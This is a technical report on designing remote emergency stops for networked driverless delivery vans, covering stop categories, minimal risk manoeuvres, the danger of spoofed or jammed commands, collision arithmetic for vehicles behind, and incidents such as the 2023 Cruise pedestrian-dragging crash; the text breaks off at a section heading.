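# Emergency-stop design for networked autonomous vehicles that may receive spoofed commands

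## What an emergency stop does, and what a network changes

An emergency stop halts a machine to avert or reduce harm. A single deliberate human action triggers it, and it overrides the machine's other functions. On a factory floor, it is usually a red, mushroom-headed button within reach of people working near the machine. Companies that run driverless vehicles need an equivalent because software can fail, streets can flood, and nobody sits in the vehicle to brake. This is often a command that a person in a control room sends over a mobile network. An attacker can stop the vehicle by forging that command or prevent a stop by blocking it.

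The examples and calculations from here on use a driverless delivery van that travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on an urban road. A supervisor oversees the van through a mobile network, and it belongs to a fleet of 1,000 identical vans.

### The red button

Designers usually start with *Safety of machinery* (2015), standard 13850 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025.

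The standard requires that a single human action start the stop, which rules out a confirmation prompt. The function must be available and operational at all times. It must override all other functions in every operating mode without impairing other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people or fire suppression. It must stop hazardous movement without creating additional hazards or needing further intervention, and the stop must hold until someone deliberately resets it.

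One short clause is important for vehicles. It requires that a person must not have to consider the effects of pressing the button before deciding to press it. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a press should hit the button immediately. That is reasonable only because the designer has already established that the machine is less dangerous at rest than in motion.

ISO also treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace guards and other safeguards. The European Union's Machinery Regulation has the same rule and calls emergency stop devices a backup. According to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Neither text was written for a van on a public road, which needs approval under vehicle law, so a designer can borrow their principles but cannot claim compliance by following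 them.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, classifies stops by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, by the robot maker Universal Robots, lists three kinds.

- Stop category 0 removes power immediately. In the van, a relay would disconnect the traction battery. The motor would stop pushing, but the van would roll on at nearly 50 km/h unless the same relay also applied the brakes. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives "uncontrolled stop" as its example of this category, and for a vehicle the phrase is apt.
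- Stop category 1 is a controlled stop followed by removal of power. The van would brake along a steered path, come to rest, set its parking brake and only then disconnect the drive.
- Stop category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on. The van does this at every pedestrian crossing: it halts, holds still and stays ready to move.

Only stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for dangerous situations, according to *Stop Category* by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, which assigns category 2 to changes of operating mode. Category 2 leaves the drive powered, so a fault or a stray command could set the machine moving again. The ABB robot manual in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a category 1 stop that cuts drive power after about one second, whereas the van, braking firmly at 4 m/s², needs three and a half seconds to come to a standstill.

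The same ABB manual distinguishes the emergency stop from the protective stop, which a robot makes when a sensor detects a person. When the van's radar detects a child in the road and the van brakes, that is a protective stop. A halt at a red light or a delivery address is an ordinary operating stop. Both rely on sensors, a computer and brakes on board the van, so neither needs a network. The remote emergency stop is for dangers that the on-board system has missed or misjudged, or that nobody could detect from the van, such as a software fault that engineers have just found in another van of the fleet. Under the machinery rule about backups, it cannot replace collision avoidance.

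### From the factory floor to the road

A van moving at 13.9 m/s has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 96 kilojoules per tonne, or some 290 kilojoules if its mass is three tonnes. The brakes have to turn all of it into heat, and the van keeps moving while they do. Unlike a stopped press, a stopped van may also block a tram track or a fire station, or stand just beyond a blind bend with traffic behind it. The clause that spares the person at the button from weighing the effects therefore loses its justification. Either the vehicle's software must weigh them at the moment of the stop, or the supervisor must.

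The van's supervisor is poorly placed to recognise a hazard. ISO tells designers to decide which machinery a button controls partly by what a person at the button can see, and by whether sight, noise or smell would reveal the hazard. The supervisor has only camera pictures and data, and may not be looking at either. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021) explains that Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021, provided that a human "technical supervisor" can deactivate them at any time. But this person has no duty to monitor the vehicle constantly, according to slides from Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The system must raise an alert when a deactivation is needed.

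Suppose the supervisor takes three seconds to read such an alert and press the button. The van travels 42 metres in that time. If the command then takes half a second to reach the brakes, the van travels another 7 metres before it begins to slow.

In a typical arrangement, the half-second goes like this:

1. The supervisor presses the button. The operator station composes a short message that contains the van's identity, the word "stop", the time and a running number.
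2. The fleet operator's server checks that this supervisor may command this van, attaches a proof of origin and records the command. German law requires the vehicle's registered keeper to store external commands sent to the vehicle.
3. The message crosses the internet to the mobile network, which routes it to the cell tower nearest the van.
4. The tower transmits it by radio, and the van's modem picks it up.
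5. A gateway, the computer that separates the modem from the van's internal network, checks the proof and the running number. It either passes the request on or discards it.
6. The driving computer, or a separate stop controller, turns "stop" into a motion: how hard to brake and where to steer.
7. The brake controller builds up pressure at the wheels while the motor controller removes the driving torque.
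8. At standstill the parking brake engages, and the van sends a confirmation back along the same path.

A hard-wired emergency stop has almost none of this. In the common design, the machine can run only while current flows through the button. Pressing the button or severing the cable breaks the circuit and stops the machine. A stop command sent over a network must arrive to take effect. If it gets lost between the second step and the fifth, the van keeps driving, and the supervisor finds out only because no confirmation comes back.

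The fleet operator cannot eliminate that weakness. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that the connection depends on cell towers and network load, both outside the manufacturer's control. A second network connection helps, but they consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable link. A remote button alone therefore cannot satisfy ISO's "available at all times" or the German "at any time", and the vehicle needs an onboard system that can stop it when the link is down.

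### Terms for driving and stopping

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering society SAE International. Brettin and colleagues quote it at length. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human driver. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. The van's ODD, for example, might be the mapped streets of one city with speed limits up to 50 km/h, and no snow.

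J3016 defines two kinds of remote human help. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS still does the driving. In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A remote emergency stop fits neither category well, because it is meant to end the trip and the person who presses the button leaves the braking to the ADS. This report calls anyone who performs one of these roles a *remote operator*, including the van's supervisor.

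When the van cannot or should not continue, it carries out a *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM) to reach a *minimal risk condition* (MRC), a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash. United Nations drafting papers now use the term "mitigated risk condition" and keep the abbreviation. Under one of them, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to end fully stopped with the parking brake on. The possible endings it lists are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

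Those four outcomes are not equally safe, and the definition does not require them to be, because "minimal" is relative to what the vehicle can still do. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes an "attainable" MRC, the best state this particular ADS can reach with its present limitations, from an "expected" one, the state that would be reasonable given the rest of the vehicle and the road. J3016 as written means the attainable kind, although people often use the term for the expected kind. If the van has lost its right-hand sensors and there is an empty parking bay 40 metres ahead on the right, its attainable MRC may be a halt in the traffic lane, while its expected MRC is a halt in the bay. German law is closer to the expected kind. Section 1d of the Road Traffic Act, in the text given by Verkehrslexikon, describes a standstill at the safest possible place with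 the hazard lights on, and allows either the vehicle or the technical supervisor to initiate it.

A *safe state* is a stricter standard than an MRC. Brettin and colleagues adopt a definition under which a system in a safe state poses no unreasonable risk, and they note that the risk in an MRC may exceed that threshold. They add that a vehicle that simply brakes without analysing its surroundings has not performed an MRM. It may still end up in an MRC, as it may after any other manoeuvre. This criticism applies to a stop button that only triggers hard braking in a straight line.

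This distinction matters for regulation. The first global rules for driverless systems require manufacturers to demonstrate that an ADS poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026), and a record of vehicles reaching an MRC does not obviously demonstrate that. In an April 2026 proposal, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that the draft rules do not require anyone to report an MRC reached in an unsafe place and do not define an unsafe place. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object.

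### Terms for attack and proof

A red emergency-stop button on a wall needs no password because only someone inside the building can press it, and colleagues can see who did. A stop command sent over a network can come from someone outside the building whom nobody sees.

A *spoofed* command is a message made to look as if it came from an authorised sender. *Authentication* is the check that a message did come from an authorised sender and that nobody altered it on the way. A common method is the *message authentication code* (MAC), a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key:

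tag = MAC(key, message)

The van holds the same key. Its gateway computes a tag from the message it received and accepts the command only if the result matches the tag sent with it. An attacker who changes "van 417" to "van 418" would need a new tag, and without the key can only guess it. A single guess at a 128-bit tag has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right.

The code leaves other attacks open. In a *replay*, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Tuesday's stop command still has a valid tag on Wednesday, so the message in the example carries a time and a running number, and the gateway can refuse a number it has already received. *Jamming* floods the radio link with noise so that genuine messages do not arrive, and a tag does not help against that. A tag also does not reveal that a thief is using the supervisor's login, or that the supervisor has picked the wrong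 van from a list.

The Machinery Regulation already requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, and it does not allow an interrupted network connection to lead to a hazardous situation. Both requirements apply to jamming, because the attacker interrupts the connection deliberately.

### Four ways to get it wrong

A stop system can fail in four ways. In a *false stop*, the van stops although no authorised person ordered it and no real danger required it. In a *missed stop*, the van does not receive or does not obey a genuine stop command. In a *false release*, someone without authority sets a stopped van free to move, or someone with authority does so before it is safe. In a *withheld release*, the van stays stopped after the reason for the stop has gone. Measures that reduce one of these failures tend to make another more likely.

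To prevent jamming from causing missed stops, the fleet operator programs the vans to halt whenever they have received nothing from the server for two seconds. A jammer can no longer keep a van moving for long, but it can now stop vans at will, and every underpass with poor reception causes a false stop.

The operator might then try to reduce false stops by requiring a second supervisor to confirm each stop command. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,000 vans each drive ten hours a day, and each van has one false stop per 1,000 hours and needs one genuine stop per 10,000. The fleet then has ten false stops and one genuine stop a day. If confirmation filters out 99% of the false stops, but 5% of the genuine commands fail because the second supervisor is away from the desk, false stops fall from ten a day to one in ten days, while missed stops rise from none to one in twenty days.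 Confirmation therefore prevents 9.9 false stops a day but causes 0.05 missed ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed stop does less than about 200 times the harm of a false one (9.9 ÷ 0.05 = 198). The ratio could well be higher if the false stop halts a van on a quiet side street and the missed stop lets a van drive on with a person caught underneath.

Deciding how a stopped vehicle may be released involves the same kind of trade-off. For example, after an intruder remotely releases a stopped van, the operator might require a technician standing beside the vehicle to release it. If a sensor fault then stops a van across the entrance to an ambulance station, the van blocks the entrance for the forty minutes the technician spends in traffic, even though the fault clears within a minute. The operator might then let vans release themselves once their sensors report a clear path. But a van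 that stopped after knocking down a cyclist could then move off while the cyclist is lying underneath it, where no sensor points.

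## Finding out where and when stopping is dangerous

The harm from a false stop depends on where the van halts. The comparison of 9.9 false stops with 0.05 missed ones did not account for this, because it gave every false stop the same weight. A van that halts on an empty side street delivers a parcel late. On a busy through road, the same stop may cause a rear-end collision, and on a level crossing it may leave the van in front of a train. A designer therefore has to work out what a stop would do in each place the van drives before deciding how easy it should be to trigger one.

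Places where stopping is dangerous matter more when commands can be forged. A random fault can occur anywhere on the route, so a place where the van spends five seconds a day adds little to the average risk. An attacker, however, can follow the van and send a forged stop command during those five seconds, or when a lorry is close behind.

### Treating the stop as a hazard

The standard safety analysis for cars can miss this kind of danger. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the problem to definitions. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. This includes brakes that lock because of a software fault, but not brakes that work correctly when a stop command arrives. The standard also defines harm as physical injury to people, which makes it hard to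 count a van that delays an ambulance without touching anyone.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as their designers intended but are still dangerous. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a car with a remote human driver that brakes to a standstill when the radio link fails. The lost link is the triggering condition, and the sudden braking is the hazardous behaviour. The braking becomes a hazardous event only when combined with other conditions, in this example a vehicle close behind. The harm is any injury caused by the collision.

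The next step under the standard is to assess how severe the harm is and whether the people involved can avoid it. Under an SAE guideline, a rear impact at more than 4 to 10 km/h counts as potentially injurious. The driver behind has little chance of avoiding it, because they can't see that the car in front has lost its connection, and there is no red light or pedestrian to explain why it is braking.

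The same analysis applies to the delivery van, with a stop command in place of the lost link. The driver behind faces the same danger whether the command is genuine or spoofed. The van carries no passengers, but that doesn't help much. Brettin and colleagues point out that a driver who runs into an empty vehicle can still be hurt, that the impact can push the vehicle onto the pavement, and that a lorry driver may stop in time while the car behind the lorry does not.

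Regulators have noticed the problem but have mostly left it to manufacturers. The Law Commission of England and Wales warned that a remotely driven vehicle stopping in its lane might be struck from behind, and recommended that operators address this risk in their safety case. Germany's 2025 regulation on remote driving requires a system for minimal risk manoeuvres that is separate from automatic emergency braking, but does not specify what that system must be able to do.

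### The vehicle behind

To find out whether such collisions are plausible, Brettin and colleagues used drone recordings of ordinary traffic on a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. They picked out pairs of vehicles in which one was clearly following the other, and discarded pairs with pedestrians, bicycles or motorcycles alongside or in between. They used every video frame of the remaining pairs as a starting scene, which gave about 186,000 scenes. In each scene, they simulated the front vehicle braking immediately and checked whether the rear vehicle hit it.

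Two models represented the driver behind. In the sudden braking model, the driver does nothing during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². The intelligent driver model, a formula that researchers mainly use to simulate traffic flow, continuously adjusts the braking to the gap and the speeds. Its braking is often gentler at first and never exceeds the same 3.41 m/s². That limit is a compromise between values in the literature, which range from about 2 m/s² for foreseeable everyday braking to 6.5 m/s² for emergency braking.

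The table gives the percentage of start scenes that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², sudden braking model | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², intelligent driver model | Front brakes at 1.71 m/s², sudden braking model | Front brakes at 1.71 m/s², intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 s | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
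| 1.5 s | 27 | 47 | 6 | 7 |
| 2.0 s | 49 | 73 | 19 | 35 |
| 2.5 s | 65 | 86 | 37 | 83 |

Reaction time strongly affects how often scenes end in a collision. One study that Brettin and colleagues cite allows 2 seconds to cover the "overwhelming majority" of drivers, and the association of American highway officials uses 2.5 seconds, so many drivers will do better than the bottom two rows. But even at 1.5 seconds, more than a quarter of the scenes end in a collision when the front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s². Halving the deceleration greatly reduces collisions in most rows. In the intelligent driver model it makes almost no difference at 2.5 seconds, which may reflect the effect of adding a long delay to a traffic-flow formula more than how people drive.

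These percentages are not crash frequencies, because a vehicle pair that stays on camera for ten seconds contributes hundreds of nearly identical scenes. Even with a reaction time of zero, 63 scenes ended in a collision, and all 63 came from one pair. The simulation also leaves out how often a vehicle has someone close behind it and how often the link fails. It covers one stretch of road and gives the rear vehicle no automatic emergency braking, which could prevent many of these collisions. It counts only rear-end collisions, so slower braking always looks better. The study does show that the danger doesn't depend on a rare coincidence, since close following is common and a single event triggers the braking. Even if close following or link failures were rare, that would give little protection against a forged command, because the attacker chooses when to send it.

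The result is easy to check by hand for the van. Suppose the van and a car behind it both travel at 50 km/h (v = 13.9 m/s). The car's driver reacts after τ = 1.5 s and then brakes at 3.41 m/s². From the moment the van starts braking, the car covers

vτ + v²/(2 × 3.41) = 20.8 + 28.3 = 49.1 m

before it stops. The van, braking at a deceleration a, covers v²/(2a). If the car is still moving when the van comes to rest, the gap it needs is the difference between the two distances.

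- If the van brakes at 6.5 m/s², it stops in 14.8 m and the car needs a gap of about 34 m.
- If the van brakes at 3.41 m/s², the braking distances cancel out. The car needs about 21 m, which is simply the distance it covers during the reaction time.
- If the van brakes at 1.71 m/s², it takes 56.4 m to stop, and subtracting gives minus 7 m.

A negative gap is impossible, so subtraction is the wrong method for the gentlest stop. The car would come to rest before the van does, and the two are closest earlier, while both are still moving. The car catches up for as long as it is the faster of the two. Their speeds become equal when

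1.71t = 3.41(t − 1.5),

which gives t = 3.0 s, with both at about 31 km/h. By then the van has covered 34.1 m and the car 37.9 m, so the car needs a gap of about 4 m. After that the van is the faster vehicle and the gap grows again.

For comparison, in the intelligent driver model, drivers prefer a gap of 2 m plus the distance they travel in 1.6 seconds, which is 24 m at this speed. A car following at that distance stops in time if the van brakes at 3.41 m/s². If the van brakes at 6.5 m/s², the car hits the stationary van at about 30 km/h, far above the threshold for possible injury.

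### The road ahead

Braking as gently as possible is safest for the driver behind the van, but it puts anyone in front at greater risk. At 1.71 m/s² the van needs 56 m and eight seconds to stop, compared with 15 m and two seconds at 6.5 m/s².

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the van's lane, 25 m ahead, when the van starts to brake. If it decelerates at 6.5 m/s², the van stops 10 m short of the pedestrian. At 3.41 m/s² it hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h, and at 1.71 m/s² at about 37 km/h.

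A van with working sensors would make a protective stop rather than brake gently towards a pedestrian. But if the supervisor is stopping the van because its sensors have missed something, nothing on board will shorten the braking distance. Gentle braking is therefore a reasonable default when the reason for stopping is unrelated to the road ahead, such as a software recall, but a poor one when the supervisor has just seen on camera that the van is not responding to people. A single "stop" command covers both cases, and a supervisor under pressure cannot be expected to calculate braking distances. If the van can still steer out of the lane, doing so can ease the conflict between braking gently and stopping in time.

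### After the van has stopped

A van stopped in a traffic lane endangers everyone who approaches it until it is moved. A driver travelling at 50 km/h who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3.41 m/s² needs 49 m to stop. If a bend hides the van until the driver is 35 m away, the driver hits it at about 35 km/h. The danger is greater in the dark or on a wet road.

A vehicle that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the gates down and the warning lights flashing. According to *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry, the taxi reversed through the gate arm to get clear, damaging the barrier. The registry records no collision with a train. After the incident, local transport officials called for more local control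 over driverless vehicles (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Breaking the barrier was better than waiting on the tracks, but a stop command that locked the brakes would have prevented the taxi from reversing.

Suppose the danger zone around the tracks is 10 m wide and the van is 6 m long. Braking from 50 km/h at 3.41 m/s² takes about 28 m. If the command takes effect when the front of the van is between 28 m and 12 m short of the zone, the van stops with some part of it inside. The van crosses that 16 m window in just over a second. A supervisor watching delayed video cannot time a command to hit or avoid so short a window, but the van's computer can if it knows where the tracks are and is allowed to delay braking by a second or so. An attacker who has watched the van's route needs only moderately good timing to hit the window.

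Tunnels combine several of these problems. Drivers behind a stopped van may have no room to pass it or turn round, and smoke from a fire would collect in the tunnel. Mobile reception may be poor, so a supervisor who stops the van near the entrance may be unable to send it the command to drive out.

Vehicles that block emergency services have caused the most public anger. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person. This doesn't rule out harm, because it is hard to prove that a patient would have lived if the ambulance had arrived two minutes earlier. The delay is itself a risk, and so is diverting a firefighter's attention to an empty car.

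Authorities have begun to act without waiting for such proof. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded that manufacturers find a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas will require emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*), and a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors has proposed fines (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*). California's new rule penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Designers should not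 treat 30 minutes as an acceptable delay, because someone in cardiac arrest cannot wait that long.

In a passenger vehicle, a stop can also trap people while someone attacks the vehicle. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) relays the account of Sherman Watson, who was in the front passenger seat of an immobilised Waymo in San Francisco in May 2026 when two people attacked it. For about ten minutes, while they shattered the windscreen, Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. Nothing in the account suggests a forged command, but a robber who could send one could choose the street where the car stopped. The delivery van carries only parcels, so a forged stop would put its cargo at risk rather than passengers.

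The widest survey of such cases is Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*. They argue that the minimal risk condition reduces a vehicle's own chance of a collision on the assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Their table lists eleven entries from news reports, a legislative hearing and official documents. Seven concern vehicles that stopped or stood in the way:

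- a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine in Hollywood;
- sudden stops that impeded traffic and caused accidents, according to testimony at a hearing in the California State Assembly;
- a vehicle that, also according to testimony there, kept police from responding to a mass shooting;
- repeated unplanned stops in San Francisco that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars;
- several vehicles in Austin that pulled over in severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp;
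- about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach, one of several mass strandings;
- a robotaxi in Austin that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in 2026, until first responders steered it away by hand.

In the Austin weather case, the vehicles detected conditions they could not handle and pulled over, as their designers intended, but they stopped in bad places.

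The other four entries describe vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still or kept out of an area. One edged forward during a police stop, another drove away from officers, and others drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. The last entry describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along the road. Tandon and colleagues say that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often stops go wrong or how often they prevent something worse.

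### A stop that should have lasted

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs in detail the crash in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. It draws on two investigation reports commissioned by the robotaxi company, Cruise. The reconstruction leads to nearly the opposite conclusion from that of Tandon and colleagues, who describe the case in their text as one in which a sudden stop caused more harm. Times are relative to the moment when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

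- **−7.9 s:** A pedestrian steps onto a crossing against the signal. The robotaxi is pulling away from a green light. Its software predicts that she will be out of its lane in time, and it keeps accelerating.
- **−4.7 s:** She has left the robotaxi's lane but stops in the next one, because oncoming traffic blocks her way.
- **−2.9 s:** A Nissan with a human driver hits her at about 35 km/h without braking first.
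- **−0.8 s:** She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m in front of it. Braking now would avoid her completely. The robotaxi sends its braking command half a second later.
- **0 s:** The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h. Its collision detector wrongly classifies this as a side impact. A quarter of a second later the left front wheel runs over her.
- **1.78 s:** The robotaxi is at a standstill, with the pedestrian underneath.
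- **1.83 s:** It starts to move again in order to pull over to the side of the road.
- **By 5 s:** Remote assistance staff in Arizona connect to the vehicle, which is already on its way to the kerb.
- **5.8 s:** A wheel is slipping against her legs. The software registers the slip as a fault and gradually slows the vehicle.
- **8.8 s:** The robotaxi comes to rest. It has dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

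The robotaxi might have continued for up to 30 m if the wheel had not slipped. Its software never recognised that someone was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

The robotaxi was right to make its first stop, but made it too late. The further harm came when it left a safe standstill after a twentieth of a second and began a minimal risk manoeuvre to find a better place to stop. With the delays assumed earlier for the van's supervisor and network, the brakes would respond to a remote stop 3.5 seconds after the impact at the earliest, when the Cruise vehicle had already been moving again for more than a second and a half. A remote stop could have shortened the dragging but not prevented it, so the rule that keeps a vehicle still after a collision has to be on board.

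Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects, and stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under the vehicle. Cruise's own technical report acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman suspects that the Cruise vehicle hurried to clear the lane because the company had been heavily criticized for robotaxis that stood in traffic. The account is probably too favorable to Cruise, if anything, since the company paid for the underlying reports and parts of them are heavily redacted.

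After a collision with a person, the van should therefore stay where it is until someone has looked underneath, even in a lane where it should not normally stop. Leaving the lane requires a deliberate decision.

### Machines that fall when they stop

Some machines have no safe standstill. A four-rotor drone stays up only while its motors turn, so a stop category 0, which removes power at once, makes it fall. From 50 m it would hit the ground in a little over three seconds at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. An aeroplane that loses its engine can glide, but it still has to land somewhere. For such machines, the nearest equivalents of a controlled stop are hovering, flying back and landing, all of which need power and working controls. Cutting the motors in flight makes sense only when the alternative is worse, for example when a drone is heading for a crowd or an airport and would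 fall on empty ground. A forged motor-off command is therefore as dangerous to these machines as a forged command to accelerate is to a road vehicle.

### Rating places and speeds

Some places where stopping is dangerous can be mapped before the van leaves the depot, including level crossings, tunnels, tram tracks and fire station exits. Other dangers vary with time. The distance to the vehicle behind changes from second to second, and only sensors on the van can measure it quickly enough. A wide street that is harmless to block at night may be the main ambulance route during the evening rush.

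In the table below, an immediate stop means the van brakes in its lane at 3.41 m/s² or harder as soon as the command arrives. "Tolerable" means the stop is justified if the reason for it is serious and the van has no better manoeuvre. The ratings are judgements based on the arithmetic and incidents above, and no standard prescribes them. They assume that nobody is in the van's path. If a child is in the road, the van should brake as hard as it can, whatever is behind it. The table includes the motorway for comparison, although it is outside the van's operational design domain.

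| Place and speed | Immediate stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depot or yard, 10 km/h | Acceptable | The van stops in about 1 m, and few vehicles need to pass. |
| Side street, 30 km/h, nobody close behind | Acceptable | The van stops in about 10 m, and other drivers can see it and go round. |
| Through road, 50 km/h, more than 34 m clear behind | Tolerable | The driver behind can stop even if the van brakes at 6.5 m/s², but the van then blocks a live lane. |
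| Through road, 50 km/h, a vehicle 21 to 34 m behind | Tolerable at 3.41 m/s², unacceptable at 6.5 m/s² | Harder braking may leave the driver behind too little room. |
| Through road, 50 km/h, a vehicle less than 21 m behind | Unacceptable | A driver who needs 1.5 s to react will probably hit the van. |
| Just beyond a blind bend, 50 km/h | Unacceptable | Drivers need 49 m of clear view to stop behind the van. |
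| Tram track or fire station exit, any speed | Unacceptable | The van blocks vehicles that cannot steer round it or cannot wait. |
| Level crossing, any speed | Unacceptable | A train may arrive, and about a second more of driving at 50 km/h would clear the tracks. |
| Tunnel, any speed | Unacceptable while the van can still drive out safely | Others may be unable to pass or escape smoke, and the supervisor may lose contact. |
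| Motorway, 100 km/h | Unacceptable | A driver behind needs a gap of about 95 m if the van brakes at 6.5 m/s². |
| Any road, just after hitting a person | Acceptable, and the van should stay still | The person may be underneath. |

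## Choosing how the vehicle stops

The van can obey a stop command by braking at once in its lane, following a path it worked out earlier, pulling in at the kerb or driving on to a yard. The last three can end in better places than a traffic lane or a level crossing. But they need more of the van to be working, and the supervisor may be stopping it because part of it has failed or an intruder controls it.

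### From cutting the power to driving on

The table compares five manoeuvres for the van at 50 km/h, measured from the moment the command takes effect. The most abrupt is stop category 0 with the brakes added, which slows the van at 6.5 m/s². The others are forms of stop category 1, with braking at 3.41 m/s². Pulling over assumes a free bay 100 m ahead, and driving on assumes a yard 500 m away that the van reaches at 30 km/h.

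| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Distance and time | Hazards it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut drive power and apply the brakes | Brakes with their own store of pressure or power | 15 m, 2 s | A car behind may hit the van, which may leave its lane on a bend or stop on a crossing. |
| Controlled braking in lane | Brakes, steering, power, a computer and sensors that find the lane | 28 m, 4 s | The van blocks a live lane. |
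| Braking with steering along a stored path | Brakes, steering, power and a simple controller that tracks the van's movement | 28 m or more, at least 4 s | Someone may have entered the path since the computer planned it. |
| Pulling over | All of the above, plus a working planner and sensors facing sideways and backwards | 100 m, 9 s | The van may hit a cyclist or car as it moves across. |
| Driving on to a safer place | The whole ADS | 500 m, 1 minute | The original danger continues all the way. |

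The simplest method is to brake without steering. If the wheels straighten on a bend of 100 m radius, the van ends up about 1 m off its line after a 15 m stop and about 4 m off after a 28 m stop, which would put it on the pavement or in the oncoming lane. A stop without steering therefore has to be short and hard, which is the worst kind for the driver behind.

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets minimum requirements only for the two simplest types, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). The shoulder stop (type 3) belongs to a second part of the standard, which *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites as a draft. Under the published part, the automated driving system chooses the type that best reduces the risk, given the state of the vehicle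 and the traffic. The aim is the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest, and the vehicle may break traffic rules to achieve it, for instance by stopping in a lane.

The right type of stop also depends on the fault. The British Standards Institution's definition, *Minimal risk condition*, gives two examples. A vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (laser scanner) might stop immediately.

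Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that judges a stopped condition by how often vehicles enter it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. By that measure, a rare two-minute stop in a lane may be better than frequent hour-long stops in a bus bay.

### Acting on the brakes or asking the computer

A remote stop command can apply the brakes directly, or it can request that the driving computer stop the vehicle as safely as it can.

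If the gateway sends the command straight to the brake controller, the van stops even when the driving computer has frozen, misread the road or been taken over by an intruder. But the van also stops on the tracks if the command arrives while it is on a level crossing. If the gateway instead sends the command to the driving computer, a working computer keeps driving for the extra second needed to clear the tracks. However, a frozen computer does nothing, and a compromised one can acknowledge the command and keep driving.

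An uncompromised computer can also carry out a requested stop unsafely. The supervisor may have pressed the button because the ADS failed to detect something, and the same ADS then controls how the vehicle stops. If it has not detected a cyclist, it may hit the cyclist while pulling over. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because its software kept the car moving to reach a better place to stop.

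A requested stop resembles what ISO calls a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which is a function of the ADS. A direct stop resembles a *failure mitigation strategy*, a function of the vehicle that brings it to a controlled stop in its path when the ADS can no longer do so. The match is imperfect because the standard's minimal risk manoeuvre happens only when the ADS cannot continue driving, whereas a supervisor may recall a van over a software fault that its ADS has not detected. The standard also does not cover how a system decides to begin the manoeuvre. A designer therefore has to specify what a remote command triggers.

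### A controller with a deadline

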